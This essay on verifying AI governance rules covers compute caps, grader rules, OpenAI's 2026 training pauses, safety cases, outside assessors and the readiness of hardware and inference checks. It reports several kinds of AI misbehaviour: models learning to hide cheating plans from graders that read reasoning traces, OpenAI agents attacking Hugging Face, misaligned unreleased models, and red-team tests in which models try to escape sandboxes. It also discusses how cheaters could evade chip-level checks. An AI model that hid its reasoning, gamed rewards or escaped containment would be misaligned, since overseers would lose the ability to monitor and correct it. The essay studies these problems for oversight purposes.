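A cap on compute is much easier to define. The training program adds up its operations and stops at a set total. But the developer can edit the program, so the cap binds only if someone else controls the count or the chips enforce it.

In reinforcement learning, the count also has to include answers that the program discards. On the assumptions behind the earlier formula, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6. If the program generates ten answers of equal length and trains on one, it uses about 26 operations per parameter for each token it trains on. Counting only the training step would give 6, less than a quarter of the total.

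The developer could also stop a run at the cap, save the weights, and resume training under another name. The cap would therefore have to apply to the total training behind a given set of weights. An inspector could compare the hash of a run's starting weights with the hashes of the final weights from earlier runs, but only for runs the developer had declared.

Developers can also restrict what they show to graders, the programs or models that score answers during reinforcement learning. If a grader reads the reasoning trace and penalizes the model for describing a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out of the trace but still follow it. OpenAI's training guidelines therefore recommend hiding the trace from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

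A rule that keeps reasoning traces out of the grader's input would be easier for outsiders to check than most limits on training. An inspector would read the code that assembles the input, then search saved inputs for text from the traces. The inspector would also need assurance that no other graders were in use. Even if the rule is followed, rewards for final answers can change how a model reasons, because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer.

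### Approval gates

An approval gate is a point that a project can't pass until somebody authorises it. Most current gates for advanced AI come from companies' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published protocols for assessing and protecting against severe risks from their models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards while a model is still in development if it reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

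OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described three stages, with a safety review required before a model advances from one to the next. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments called sandboxes. In the second stage, employees use the model for practical work, and in the third it becomes available outside the company. The tests differ by stage because OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring when it is less certain how the model will behave.

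OpenAI concluded that it should train its most advanced models without live internet access. It tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape the sandbox, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. An outside tester could repeat that exercise and report whether the barriers held. A review meeting is harder to check, because a signed form shows that someone approved the next stage but not how carefully they considered it.

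The company that sets these gates can also change them. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. OpenAI had good reasons to tighten the rules that month, but it could also loosen them when a competitor was ahead.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI changed its rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says these developments had made stronger safeguards more urgent at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two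 weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Sam Altman gave a further reason for slowing down when he told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted on the blog thezvi).

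The pause also came with a rule for stopping individual runs. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates, and automated investigators follow up anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the system adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors.

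On those targets, a run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Stopping it within an hour may be soon enough to catch a model that is slowly learning to cheat. But an hour could be far too long if agents are already breaking into another company's computers, so the sandbox still has to contain them until the run stops.

That summer, Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, for several weeks. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations as well, and announced both steps on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

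Both pauses were voluntary, and outsiders had little way to confirm them. Power readings would not have helped much, because a data centre can use the idle chips for other work, and OpenAI went on running smaller experiments. An inspector would have needed a complete list of the company's computing jobs.

The pauses show that a leading developer can delay its largest run for safety reasons and accept the consequences. Help Net Security reports that the new security standards caused substantial engineering work, expense and delays to research. The pauses are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it were far behind its rivals, or if the danger were less public than an attack on another firm.

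### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a more regular procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In AI, safety cases have usually addressed whether a system is safe to release. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy.

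A safety case for training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer can test the latest checkpoint, but further training will change it. Much of the safety case must therefore show that the sandbox would hold if the model became more capable, and that staff would notice and stop the run in time. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new abilities emerge as models advance.

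The guidelines call for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, the measures include having developers use AI agents and human reviewers to find training tasks that reward cheating, then correct the tasks or the graders. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested and set a level at which this blocks further progress. They should keep records of the agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite, and the monitoring system should automatically pause a run if it detects a serious problem and nobody responds.

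卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a proposed approval procedure that requires more than a single signature. Another member of the team must write a "dissent report" on any holes in the safety case, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every run that depends on the safety case if a later discovery, such as a new security flaw, undermines it.

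Separate vetoes help if the reviewers notice different problems, but less so if they all rely on the same tests, work for the same company and want the model to succeed. 卜 reports that the guidelines would also let internal oversight bodies read the safety cases and give auditors enough access to check them. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings and tell any affected outsiders as soon as possible.

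OpenAI was still putting these practices into effect when it published them. They apply only to reinforcement learning, so a safety case would not cover pretraining or how staff and customers later use the model. They are also OpenAI's own guidelines, and no regulator has to approve a training run before it starts.

The procedure depends on staff who are willing to object. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns internally about new model designs that could be harder to understand and control. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, the case may make employees more hesitant to object when they have to write a dissent report.

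### What outside assessors can examine

In November, OpenAI signed agreements that give four outside assessors some of the evidence needed to test a safety case. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using checkpoints, records of what the model did during training, and monitoring results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. This comes closer to the rule's third clause than a test of the finished model does, because it covers behaviour during training.

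Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not tried it during internal use.
- The model's reasoning would reveal an attempt.

For the first claim, Apollo will receive training data, checkpoints and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

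The other two assessors have narrower tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks studying the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents, but it can't publish results about models that remain internal. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR might find that a model behaved badly during the run, and Apollo might find that the rewards encouraged that behavior. Neither is responsible for checking whether somebody wrote a dissent report before the run began, or whether OpenAI went ahead after a veto.

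## Which mechanism suits which rule, and which are ready?

The right mechanism for a rule depends on who applies the rule, who might cheat, and whether anyone has built the mechanism. The assessors working inside OpenAI, for example, are there because the company agreed to let them in. A regulator with legal powers could demand entry, while a foreign government might have neither an invitation nor a legal right to enter.

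### Four levels of readiness

Ansari's two taxonomies rate each mechanism on a four-level scale. The hardware study adapts this scale from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate a technology from 1 (a first idea) to 9 (proven use).

| Rating | Meaning in the hardware study | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable (7–9) | A working prototype or production system exists | Cloud billing records, physical inspections |
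| Near-term (4–6) | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on compute customers, software that locates chips |
| Requires R&D (2–3) | Technically plausible, but no working prototype exists | On-chip meters, proofs of training |
| Speculative (1) | A concept without a clear path to use | Chips that need several parties' approval to start a run |

Where the literature disagreed, Ansari chose the less optimistic rating. Some mechanisms have two ratings because they have two versions. For example, remote attestation is near-term if it builds on existing commercial chips, but requires R&D if it must withstand a state that holds the chips.

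*Beyond Training* keeps the four labels but defines the top one, "currently deployable", differently. A mechanism gets that label if a major provider already uses the underlying commercial technology, whether or not the technology would give a regulator reliable evidence. Ansari also gives rough timelines of two to three years for near-term mechanisms and five to ten for those that require R&D.

### How strong is the adversary?

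The hardware study sorts potential cheaters into three tiers. A commercial company that wanted to avoid licence fees or reporting duties would probably alter firmware, disguise its computing jobs, or look for a flaw in the way a chip checks its licence. Signed firmware and secure boot can, in principle, prevent most of this.

The second tier is well-resourced non-state groups. They can also attack the hardware, for instance by measuring a chip's power use to work out its secret key, or by disturbing its voltage so that a licence check fails. The tools for this can be bought. States, the third tier, have laboratories that can edit a chip's circuits, and may be able to plant a flaw in a whole production run.

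Ansari argues that cheating should cost the first two tiers more than complying, and that a state's cheating should leave evidence that others can find. Scher and Thiergart set a higher standard for treaties: verification and enforcement should make violations vastly more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They accept that weaker measures could help in combination. The higher standard makes sense for treaties because a state that expects a military advantage might spend billions of dollars on cheating, whereas a company might give up if cheating cost twice as much as a licence.

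### Treaties need what is least ready

The hardware study then assesses how well each mechanism suits four scenarios: regulation within one country, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty with its own verification body, and industry self-regulation.

| Scenario | Mechanisms that fit best | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Billing records, workload classification, identity checks, compute licensing, attestation of computing jobs | Mostly deployable or near-term |
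| Bilateral agreement | Chip location, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment, remote disablement | Export controls are in force; several others need R&D |
| Multilateral treaty | On-chip meters, proofs of training, sealed guarantee processors, off-switches, inspections, supply-chain controls | Mostly require R&D; inspections are deployable |
| Self-regulation | Billing records, attestation of computing jobs, internal compute limits, refusal of service by cloud companies | Mostly deployable, but only for firms that agree |

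The mechanisms most needed for treaties are mostly the least mature, because the evidence they must provide is hard to produce. A treaty body needs evidence it can believe without trusting the company, the cloud provider or the government.

On-chip mechanisms may also not be ready in time. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, they would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. Governments can require new chip features only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari suggests this advantage could fade by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are rough because they depend on how quickly other countries learn to make advanced chips and how well distributed training works.

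Ansari advises legislators not to write laws that assume these mechanisms already exist, because nobody could enforce such laws. Governments should pay for the research and, in the meantime, agree on standards for chip registries and customer identity checks. They could start with domestic rules and add bilateral agreements before a full treaty, much as nuclear arms control began with agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union.

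### Ready for ordinary users, but not for states

Mechanisms for models in use look much readier at first. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms had commercial technology in production, two were near-term, two required R&D and one was speculative. Major providers already count tokens, limit how many requests a customer can make, filter outputs and suspend accounts.

Ansari then tested the mechanisms against four roles at three levels of capability:

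- The developer trains the original model.
- The deployer runs the model and offers it to others.
- The user sends it queries.
- The fine-tuner retrains it or builds it into a new system.

One company can have several roles, but separating the roles shows where protection fails. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary's capability | User | Deployer |
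|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High (state level) | 3 | 0 |

Most of these mechanisms run on the provider's systems, which a user has to go through. A state can instead run a model on its own servers, without the provider's token counts, filters and account limits. Ansari rated 17 mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer and three partly effective: attestation of the computing environment, signatures on a model's instructions to software tools, and rate limits.

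A fine-tuner can remove safeguards that depend on the model's own behaviour, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests. A separate filter or an account suspension can survive fine-tuning if the fine-tuner doesn't also control the servers. Attestation can reveal that the weights have changed. For developers, 45 of the 60 ratings are "not applicable" because these mechanisms apply only after the developer has finished training.

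The figure of 15 out of 20 is therefore encouraging for a regulator concerned with ordinary misuse of commercial services, but of little use to a government that wants to check another government's models.

### Can a check on inference replace a check on training?

Some training and inference mechanisms do the same job. Billing records, for example, measure compute during training, and token counts measure it during inference. Ansari found hardware counterparts of this kind for nine of the inference-time mechanisms. Three others depend on evidence from hardware. Enforcing a rule that a model must run within one country, for instance, requires evidence of where the chips are. Seven have no hardware counterpart, and the last, zero-knowledge proofs of inference, works so differently from proof of training that a regulator would need both.

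For the nine mechanisms with a direct counterpart, Ansari proposes a "conditional substitution principle". A regulator can get comparable coverage by applying the mechanism at either stage, on two conditions:

1. The regulated activity happens mainly at the stage where the regulator applies the mechanism.
2. Developers have only limited scope to replace training compute with inference compute, or the reverse.

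Suppose a regulator wants to know who has a model with a certain dangerous ability, and requires identity checks only for customers who rent large training clusters. If the ability comes almost entirely from large training runs, the checks will identify most customers who have it. But if a customer can get the same ability by having a smaller model generate thousands of answers and pick the best, they never need to rent a large training cluster. The regulator then needs identity checks for both training and inference. Evidence from chips also becomes more important, because both stages need chips.

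Ansari argues that inference compute is already the main source of new capability in the most advanced models. If so, the second condition often fails where regulators most need it to hold, and the principle is mainly a warning against regulating only one stage. It also has no threshold for how much substitution is too much, so a regulator could use it to notice a gap but not to show that the gap is small enough to ignore.

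The first clause of the hypothetical rule has this gap, because it caps only training compute.

### Access in place of technology

Physical inspection is an exception to the discouraging hardware result, because it suits treaties and governments could begin it now. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater access can often replace technology that isn't ready. In November 2024, they roughly estimated how long different approaches would take.

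| Task | With new technology | With more access |
|---|---|---|
| Find out where chips are | Chips answer timed signals from known servers: 2–4 years | Inspectors count chips at declared sites: under a year |
| Check that chips aren't part of a large training run | Sealed processors monitor existing chips: 1–2 years to develop, about a year to produce and install | Inspectors and cameras check that small groups of chips have only slow outside connections: needs only minor changes to existing equipment |

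They also suggest a way to make power readings more useful. An inspector reads the code for an approved job once and measures how much power the chips use while running it. After that, the inspector only needs to check whether new power readings match. The operator could try to design a forbidden job with the same power pattern, but that should be harder than disguising a job from an inspector who has no pattern to compare it with.

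Access works best for questions about physical things, such as how many chips a building contains or how they are connected. To learn what the chips computed, a verifier may have to rerun part of the work, which requires access to the code. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government might guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. In such cases, persuading the government to grant access may be as hard as solving the engineering problem that access would avoid.

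Baker and colleagues also expect that methods relying on people will be available first. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and whether those people are loyal or can lie convincingly. Separate monitoring devices could come next, since engineers could attach some to existing chips. Security features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but states might have to replace chips that prove insecure.

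Baker and colleagues think that states could probably get around both the devices and the chip features until researchers make substantial progress. Among other things, engineers still need reliable tamper-proof enclosures for servers. The paper outlines a plausible solution to every problem it identifies, but many of the technologies are still unbuilt or untested against determined attackers.

All three groups of researchers agree that inspectors or other people could start work soon, and that technical checks on a hostile state need more research. They differ most on timing. Scher and Thiergart estimate two or three years in total for sealed processors, while Ansari cites an estimate of five and a half to eight years for on-chip mechanisms. Much of this gap arises because Scher and Thiergart would attach the processors to existing chips, while the longer estimate includes the time new chips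 take to replace old ones. But when Ansari reviewed the field 17 months after Scher and Thiergart's report, nobody had made such a processor or tested one against physical attack, so it is safer to count the two or three years from the start of a serious project.

They also differ in how much they cover mechanisms that rely on people. Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers depend on staff or intelligence agencies. The hardware taxonomy includes inspections but not interviews or whistleblowers, so it probably somewhat overstates the gap for treaties.

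### The four clauses in practice

The hypothetical rule permits deployment only if training stayed under a compute cap, excluded a named dataset and kept a safety cost below a limit, and the deployed model is the one that was audited. Ansari's ratings cover most of the tools for checking the compute cap and the deployed model's identity. For data records and safety limits, the best guide to readiness is how far people have tested each tool.

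Suppose a rule caps training compute at 10^25 FLOP and a company declares 8 × 10^24 for a model. At 50% utilisation, that takes about 4.5 million hours on H100 chips, and the company's cloud bills show exactly that amount. But the company also owns 2,000 H100s, which don't appear on any bill. Over 90 days, those chips could supply another 4.3 million hours, or about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take the total well above the cap. An inspector could discover this spare capacity by counting chips, but would also have to check what the chips were doing to find out whether the company used them for this model.

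The clause excluding a dataset is the hardest to check, because neither a data commitment nor a search reveals files that the developer left out. Compute records don't help much, because a dangerous dataset may be too small to change total compute noticeably. But someone had to obtain and load the data, so interviews and whistleblowers may reveal what technical checks miss.

To check whether reinforcement learning makes a model less safe, an outside assessor could use a second classifier to score the model's answers from sampled points in training. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to save the answers and give the assessor access. The assessor would then see training tasks and model outputs that the developer regards as valuable secrets.

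**The audited model.** Ansari rates attestation of deployed models as near-term because cloud companies already sell the underlying technology. When Ansari checked in May 2026, those companies had not built it into the main services through which customers use leading models, so the remaining obstacle is mostly a commercial decision. A company could still send some queries to servers that don't produce signed reports, so users need to be able to request one themselves.

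| Clause | Mechanism | What it would establish | What stays on trust | Cost in privacy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute cap | Billing records and identity checks | Chip-hours that known customers rented | Chips the developer owns; links between accounts | Reveals usage and ownership | Deployable; identity checks near-term |
| 1. Compute cap | Chip count and accounting for chip-hours | Too few unexplained hours for a large hidden run | Absence of hidden chips; descriptions of declared jobs | Site access, and code if the verifier reruns jobs | Count deployable; full accounting requires R&D |
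| 2. Excluded dataset | Data commitment and search | The dataset is absent from the declared files | Undeclared files; altered copies | Somebody or a trusted machine must read the data | Commitment deployable; secure search requires R&D |
| 2. Excluded dataset | Proof of fine-tuning | Every adapter update used committed data | Base model; data labels | Low | Research prototype |
| 3. Safety cost | Outside scoring of saved answers | Measured cost at sampled moments | Accuracy of the classifiers; completeness of the saved answers | Assessors see training tasks and outputs | Possible now with access |
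| 3. Safety cost | Proof of reinforcement learning | The program applied the limit at every step | Whether the cost measures real harm | Low in principle | Requires R&D |
| 4. Audited model | Attested servers | The server loaded the audited weights | Chip manufacturer; servers that don't report | Low | Near-term |
| 4. Audited model | Comparison of behaviour | The two models respond alike on test queries | Small changes; special treatment of test queries | Low | Possible now with access to the audited model |

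### Why a regulator and a treaty body would choose differently

A domestic regulator mostly deals with companies that have staff and assets within its reach. It can demand records, protect whistleblowers and punish false statements, so it can use evidence that a company could fake. For this rule, it could combine billing records and identity checks with a declaration about the data, an outside assessor for the safety cost, and attested servers once providers offer them.

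Rules could also give duties to cloud platforms. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated ten mechanisms as primary tools for platforms, more than in any other scenario, because every request to a model they host passes through their systems. Banks already play a similar role under money-laundering rules by identifying customers and reporting suspicious transactions. Regulators there have learned to expect some customers to split payments to stay below a reporting threshold. Platforms can't help once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model elsewhere.

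A treaty body can't rely on cloud records if the state it is checking controls the cloud company. It would do better to start with a chip registry, inspections, cameras and interviews, and add independent monitoring devices when they are ready. Ansari considers attestation more useful internationally than domestically, because states could set up a shared authority to check the signatures. But Ansari also rates it as only partly effective against a state that runs its own models, so the treaty body would need other evidence too.

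No available mechanism could assure one state that a hostile rival had kept a small dataset out of training or stayed below a safety limit in every round of reinforcement learning. The rival could also run an unaudited model on servers that nobody else had seen. A treaty signed soon would therefore probably need a different rule. It could more realistically limit how many chips a site connects at high speed, because inspectors can check cables and count machines. That rule would be much cruder and would stop some harmless work.

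### Which combinations help?

A second mechanism helps most when it would fail for a different reason than the first. Suppose two checks each miss 30% of violations. Together they miss only 9% if their failures are independent, but still 30% if the same flaw defeats both.

An on-chip meter and a chip's signed report are a weak check on each other if they depend on the same secret key, because anyone who extracts the key can forge both. Cloud bills are weak support for a developer's declaration if the developer owns the cloud company. A chip count by outside inspectors would be better support for either the chip's evidence or the declaration, since it doesn't depend on the chip's key or the company's accounts.

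For the second clause, a data commitment and staff interviews work well together, because the interviews may reveal files missing from the commitment. For the fourth clause, attested servers can detect a small change to the weights that a comparison of behaviour would miss, but if someone steals the signing key and loads a very different model, the comparison may reveal the switch.

The evidence for all four clauses must also concern the same model. Otherwise, a company could show that one model stayed under the compute cap, show that another avoided the excluded dataset, and deploy a third. The compute record, data record and safety log should all refer to the hash of the same finished weights, and the servers should report that hash too. If the company fine-tunes the model before release, the hash will change, so the company needs another record that links the old hash to the new one and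 shows what data and compute the fine-tuning used.

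## Where do the categories overlap or leave gaps?

A regulator who wants several independent checks needs to know which entries in a taxonomy describe separate mechanisms. This can be hard to tell, as with FlexHEG, the proposed sealed processor that would monitor an AI chip. It could count the chip's operations, report its location, produce records that support a developer's claims about a training run, and disable the chip when a licence runs out, so it would monitor, verify and enforce. In the hardware study, Ansari sorts mechanisms by their main function, so FlexHEG appears in the descriptions of at least five of the twenty entries: two for monitoring, one for verification and two for enforcement.

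### One device under several headings

These separate entries are useful to a treaty negotiator, because a state might accept a meter on its chips but refuse an off-switch, even if one device could do both jobs. They are less useful to a research funder, because several entries can depend on the same hardware. Ansari names four priorities: on-chip meters, proofs of training, FlexHEG-based claims and hardware-enforced licensing. One FlexHEG design could provide all of these except proofs of training, so those three would all suffer if engineers couldn't make its enclosure secure.

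Some entries in the hardware study nearly duplicate each other. "Remote attestation via cryptographic licensing", under verification, includes chips that slow down or stop when their authorisation expires, which is almost the same as "remote performance degradation and disablement", under enforcement. Ansari also lists approval by several parties as verification, although its purpose is to prevent unauthorised training runs.

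### Verification entries that prove little

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari says verification should give a regulator trustworthy evidence that a monitoring report is true. Ansari rates four of the seven verification entries as deployable now, but none of the four lets an outsider check a claim without trusting the company or the model.

| Entry | What existing products provide | What an outsider still has to trust |
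|---|---|---|
| Signed tool calls and reasoning | A signature that the provider checks when a customer sends the material back | The provider's own check |
| Evaluation reports | An account of a test and its result | That the developer ran the test as described and reported it honestly |
| Source records | Logs of retrieved documents, and the model's citations | The accuracy of both |
| Reasoning traces | The model's written reasoning, or a summary of it | That the trace reflects how the model reached its answer |

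If verification means checking a claim without relying on whoever makes it, evaluation reports and reasoning traces belong under observability. Ansari acknowledges the limits of both, but includes reasoning traces because other researchers treat them as a distinct verification tool.

Where these entries go affects one of the paper's main conclusions. Ansari argues that verification can catch someone who has secretly fine-tuned a model, even when filters fail. Much of the support comes from evaluation reports. Ansari rates these adequate against fine-tuners at all three levels of capability, because a test should reveal that the model has changed. But a capable fine-tuner could skip the test, submit a different model or hide bad results, and Ansari says these ratings need reconsideration. Without them, the verification group's only adequate rating against fine-tuners is for hardware attestation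 at the medium level, and the main AI services don't yet offer customers hardware attestation.

### When overlap is harmless

Reuel and colleagues accept that their capacities overlap and leave things out, but argue that these capacities capture the most important groups of problems. This defence is good enough for a research agenda. For example, their guide for readers suggests the problem of verifying computing workloads to people from five of seven technical backgrounds. The repetition does no harm, since it lets both a cryptographer and a hardware engineer find the problem.

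Overlap matters when readers count entries or treat them as independent evidence. In *Beyond Training*, Anthropic's "extended thinking" feature supports four of the fifteen "currently deployable" ratings. It counts the tokens a model uses to reason, which supports two accounting entries. It also signs the reasoning and can display it, which supports two verification entries. Other companies' products also support these ratings, so they don't all depend on Anthropic, but the fifteen ratings don't represent fifteen separate products.

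Ansari's rule against such duplication was that two mechanisms are not distinct if the same product feature provides both. On a strict reading, the two accounting entries violate this rule. Merging them would barely change the result, from 15 of 20 to 14 of 19. Double counting would do more harm if a regulator required both and believed that each was a check on the other.

Categories can also be too broad. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the subcategories "risk management" and "testing and auditing" together contain 252 of the 831 mitigations, or 30%. The MIT researchers found that both overlap with several other subcategories. They warn that a company could take almost any action on risk and claim to be doing "risk management". A regulator who required only "risk management" would learn little from a company's claim to have complied.

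### What the agreement between raters supports

Readiness ratings are judgements, so Ansari asked an engineer with no earlier role in the study to rate seven of the twenty inference-time mechanisms. Ansari drew the seven at random and sealed the original ratings before looking at the engineer's.

| Mechanism | Ansari | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-token accounting | Currently deployable | Currently deployable |
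| Output filtering | Currently deployable | Currently deployable |
| Rate limiting | Currently deployable | Currently deployable |
| Hardware attestation | Near-term | Near-term |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Requires R&D | Requires R&D |
| Signed tool calls | Currently deployable | Near-term |
| Reasoning traces | Currently deployable | Near-term |

They agreed on five of the seven, or 71%. But two people who often use the same label will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

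κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Here p(o) is the observed rate of agreement and p(e) is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person used each label. Ansari chose "currently deployable" five times out of seven and the engineer chose it three times, so the probability of both choosing it by chance is 5/7 × 3/7, or 15/49. Adding the probabilities for the other labels gives p(e) = 19/49, or 0.39, and kappa is 0.53. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

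Ansari reports this figure but emphasises a weighted kappa of 0.74, which gives larger disagreements more weight. Weighting is reasonable for an ordered scale, and Ansari chose it in advance. By a common convention, 0.74 is "substantial" agreement and 0.53 is "moderate".

The sample is too small to settle which description is better. If the raters had also agreed on signed tool calls, the weighted figure would have risen to 0.87. For a random sample of this size, a standard 95% interval for agreement runs from 8 to 18 of the 20 mechanisms.

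The engineer also disagreed in the same direction both times, accepting only three of the five "currently deployable" ratings in the sample. At that rate, Ansari's fifteen would fall to nine, although five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Ansari kept the original ratings because the rules allowed a revision only for a gap of more than one step. However, Ansari's general rule is to choose the more cautious rating when in doubt, and disagreement with an independent expert is a reason for doubt. Adopting the engineer's two ratings would have reduced the total from fifteen to thirteen.

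The check shows that two technically trained people can reach similar ratings from the same descriptions, but not that the descriptions were complete, because the engineer relied on a brief that Ansari had prepared. Ansari had confirmed companies' claimed features by searching their documents for keywords, without reading every document in full. One document, Amazon's guide to its Bedrock service, is about 4,800 pages long. The engineer also didn't review Ansari's 240 judgements about adversaries or 80 judgements about governance scenarios.

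Neither this check nor the MIT researchers' count of how many mitigations fit their categories tested whether a taxonomy improves decisions. To test this, researchers could give two groups of officials the same rule and budget, but give only one group the taxonomy. Independent experts could then judge which group chose better mechanisms.

### The same labels on two different scales

*Beyond Training* describes its readiness scale as identical to the hardware study's, but the wording differs at all four levels.

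| Label | Hardware study | *Beyond Training* |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or production system exists | A major provider uses the underlying technology commercially |
| Near-term | Needs engineering, but no fundamental research | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling up |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | Basic research exists, but key components are missing |
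| Speculative | A concept with no clear path to use | An academic concept with no production-stage implementation |

A working prototype can earn the top rating in the hardware study but not in *Beyond Training*. For example, *Beyond Training* rates zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "requires R&D", but they don't fit the hardware study's definition of that term because researchers have demonstrated them on small models. A regulator therefore shouldn't directly compare the number of deployable mechanisms in the two studies.

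*Beyond Training* also applies its own definitions unevenly. Ansari says that hardware certificates for individual outputs have academic support but no production-stage implementation. That matches the definition of "speculative", but they are rated "requires R&D". Workload classification is rated near-term because providers already generate the data internally but don't share it. Power monitoring during inference is rated speculative, although Ansari says that the meters exist and that only a product decision keeps their readings from customers. This lower rating doesn't follow from the definitions, though it may still be fair, since a server often processes many requests at once and someone would have to divide the energy among them.

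### A product in use may not govern anything

Companies built many of the products behind Ansari's ratings so they could bill customers, prevent abuse and allocate capacity. A product on sale shows that the technology works for those purposes. A governance mechanism also has to work when the company or its customer wants to cheat, and it has to give outsiders evidence that the company or customer would prefer to hide.

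Some providers let a customer choose where its requests are processed, and keep records by region. According to Ansari, the available evidence covers where a request was admitted and routed but doesn't confirm which chips processed it. This may satisfy a customer with a contract and a reason to trust the provider, but a regulator that suspects the provider of sending requests abroad would need evidence from the chips themselves.

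The off-switch entry covers shutting down a whole platform in a catastrophe, but the OpenAI product Ansari cites for it is a schedule for retiring old models with advance notice. Anthropic's procedures for suspending customers who break its rules are closer to an emergency control. Neither shows that a company could quickly stop a dangerous model everywhere it was running.

Products can also be discontinued. The rating for evaluation reports was based partly on OpenAI's Evals platform, which OpenAI planned to shut down on 30 November 2026.

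### What the four kinds leave out

Observability, verification, data provenance and training-process controls mostly help people discover or limit what a developer does. They don't include licensing, which requires permission before someone acts. A licensing authority could use evidence from all four, but its power comes from being able to refuse a license.

Both of Ansari's taxonomies have an entry with "licensing" in its name, but regulators would find little experience of licensing advanced AI in the examples. The hardware study rates compute licensing as currently deployable for regulatory reporting, and cites the EU threshold and the revoked US order. Both measures created duties to report or take precautions, but neither required a licence to begin a training run. The examples in *Beyond Training* are mainly commercial accounts, such as OpenAI's usage tiers, which customers reach by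 paying between $5 and $1,000.

The categories also leave out liability, which makes someone pay for harm after it happens. A court can therefore apply it even if no regulator foresaw the danger. Logs and provenance records could help a court work out whether the original developer, a company that fine-tuned the model or the user caused the harm. But how the law should divide responsibility among them is a separate question. Ansari cites an argument by Kontosis that the EU's AI Act leaves much of this question unresolved for harms after deployment. Liability could also discourage companies from keeping good records if they fear their logs will be used against them.

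Whistleblowing could come under observability, but it mainly requires legal protection from retaliation, which no monitoring tool provides. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, by MIT researchers, raises the related difficulty that taxonomies favour actions people can observe, such as setting up a hotline, over conditions such as whether staff feel safe enough to use it. Two companies could have identical reporting procedures that employees trusted at only one.

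### Controls on deployed agents

The four kinds also have no clear place for controls that stop an AI agent while it is working. Training-process controls apply earlier, and logs only record what the agent does. Even the fourth clause of the hypothetical rule would let a company deploy the audited model and then give it access to email, customer records and a bank account.

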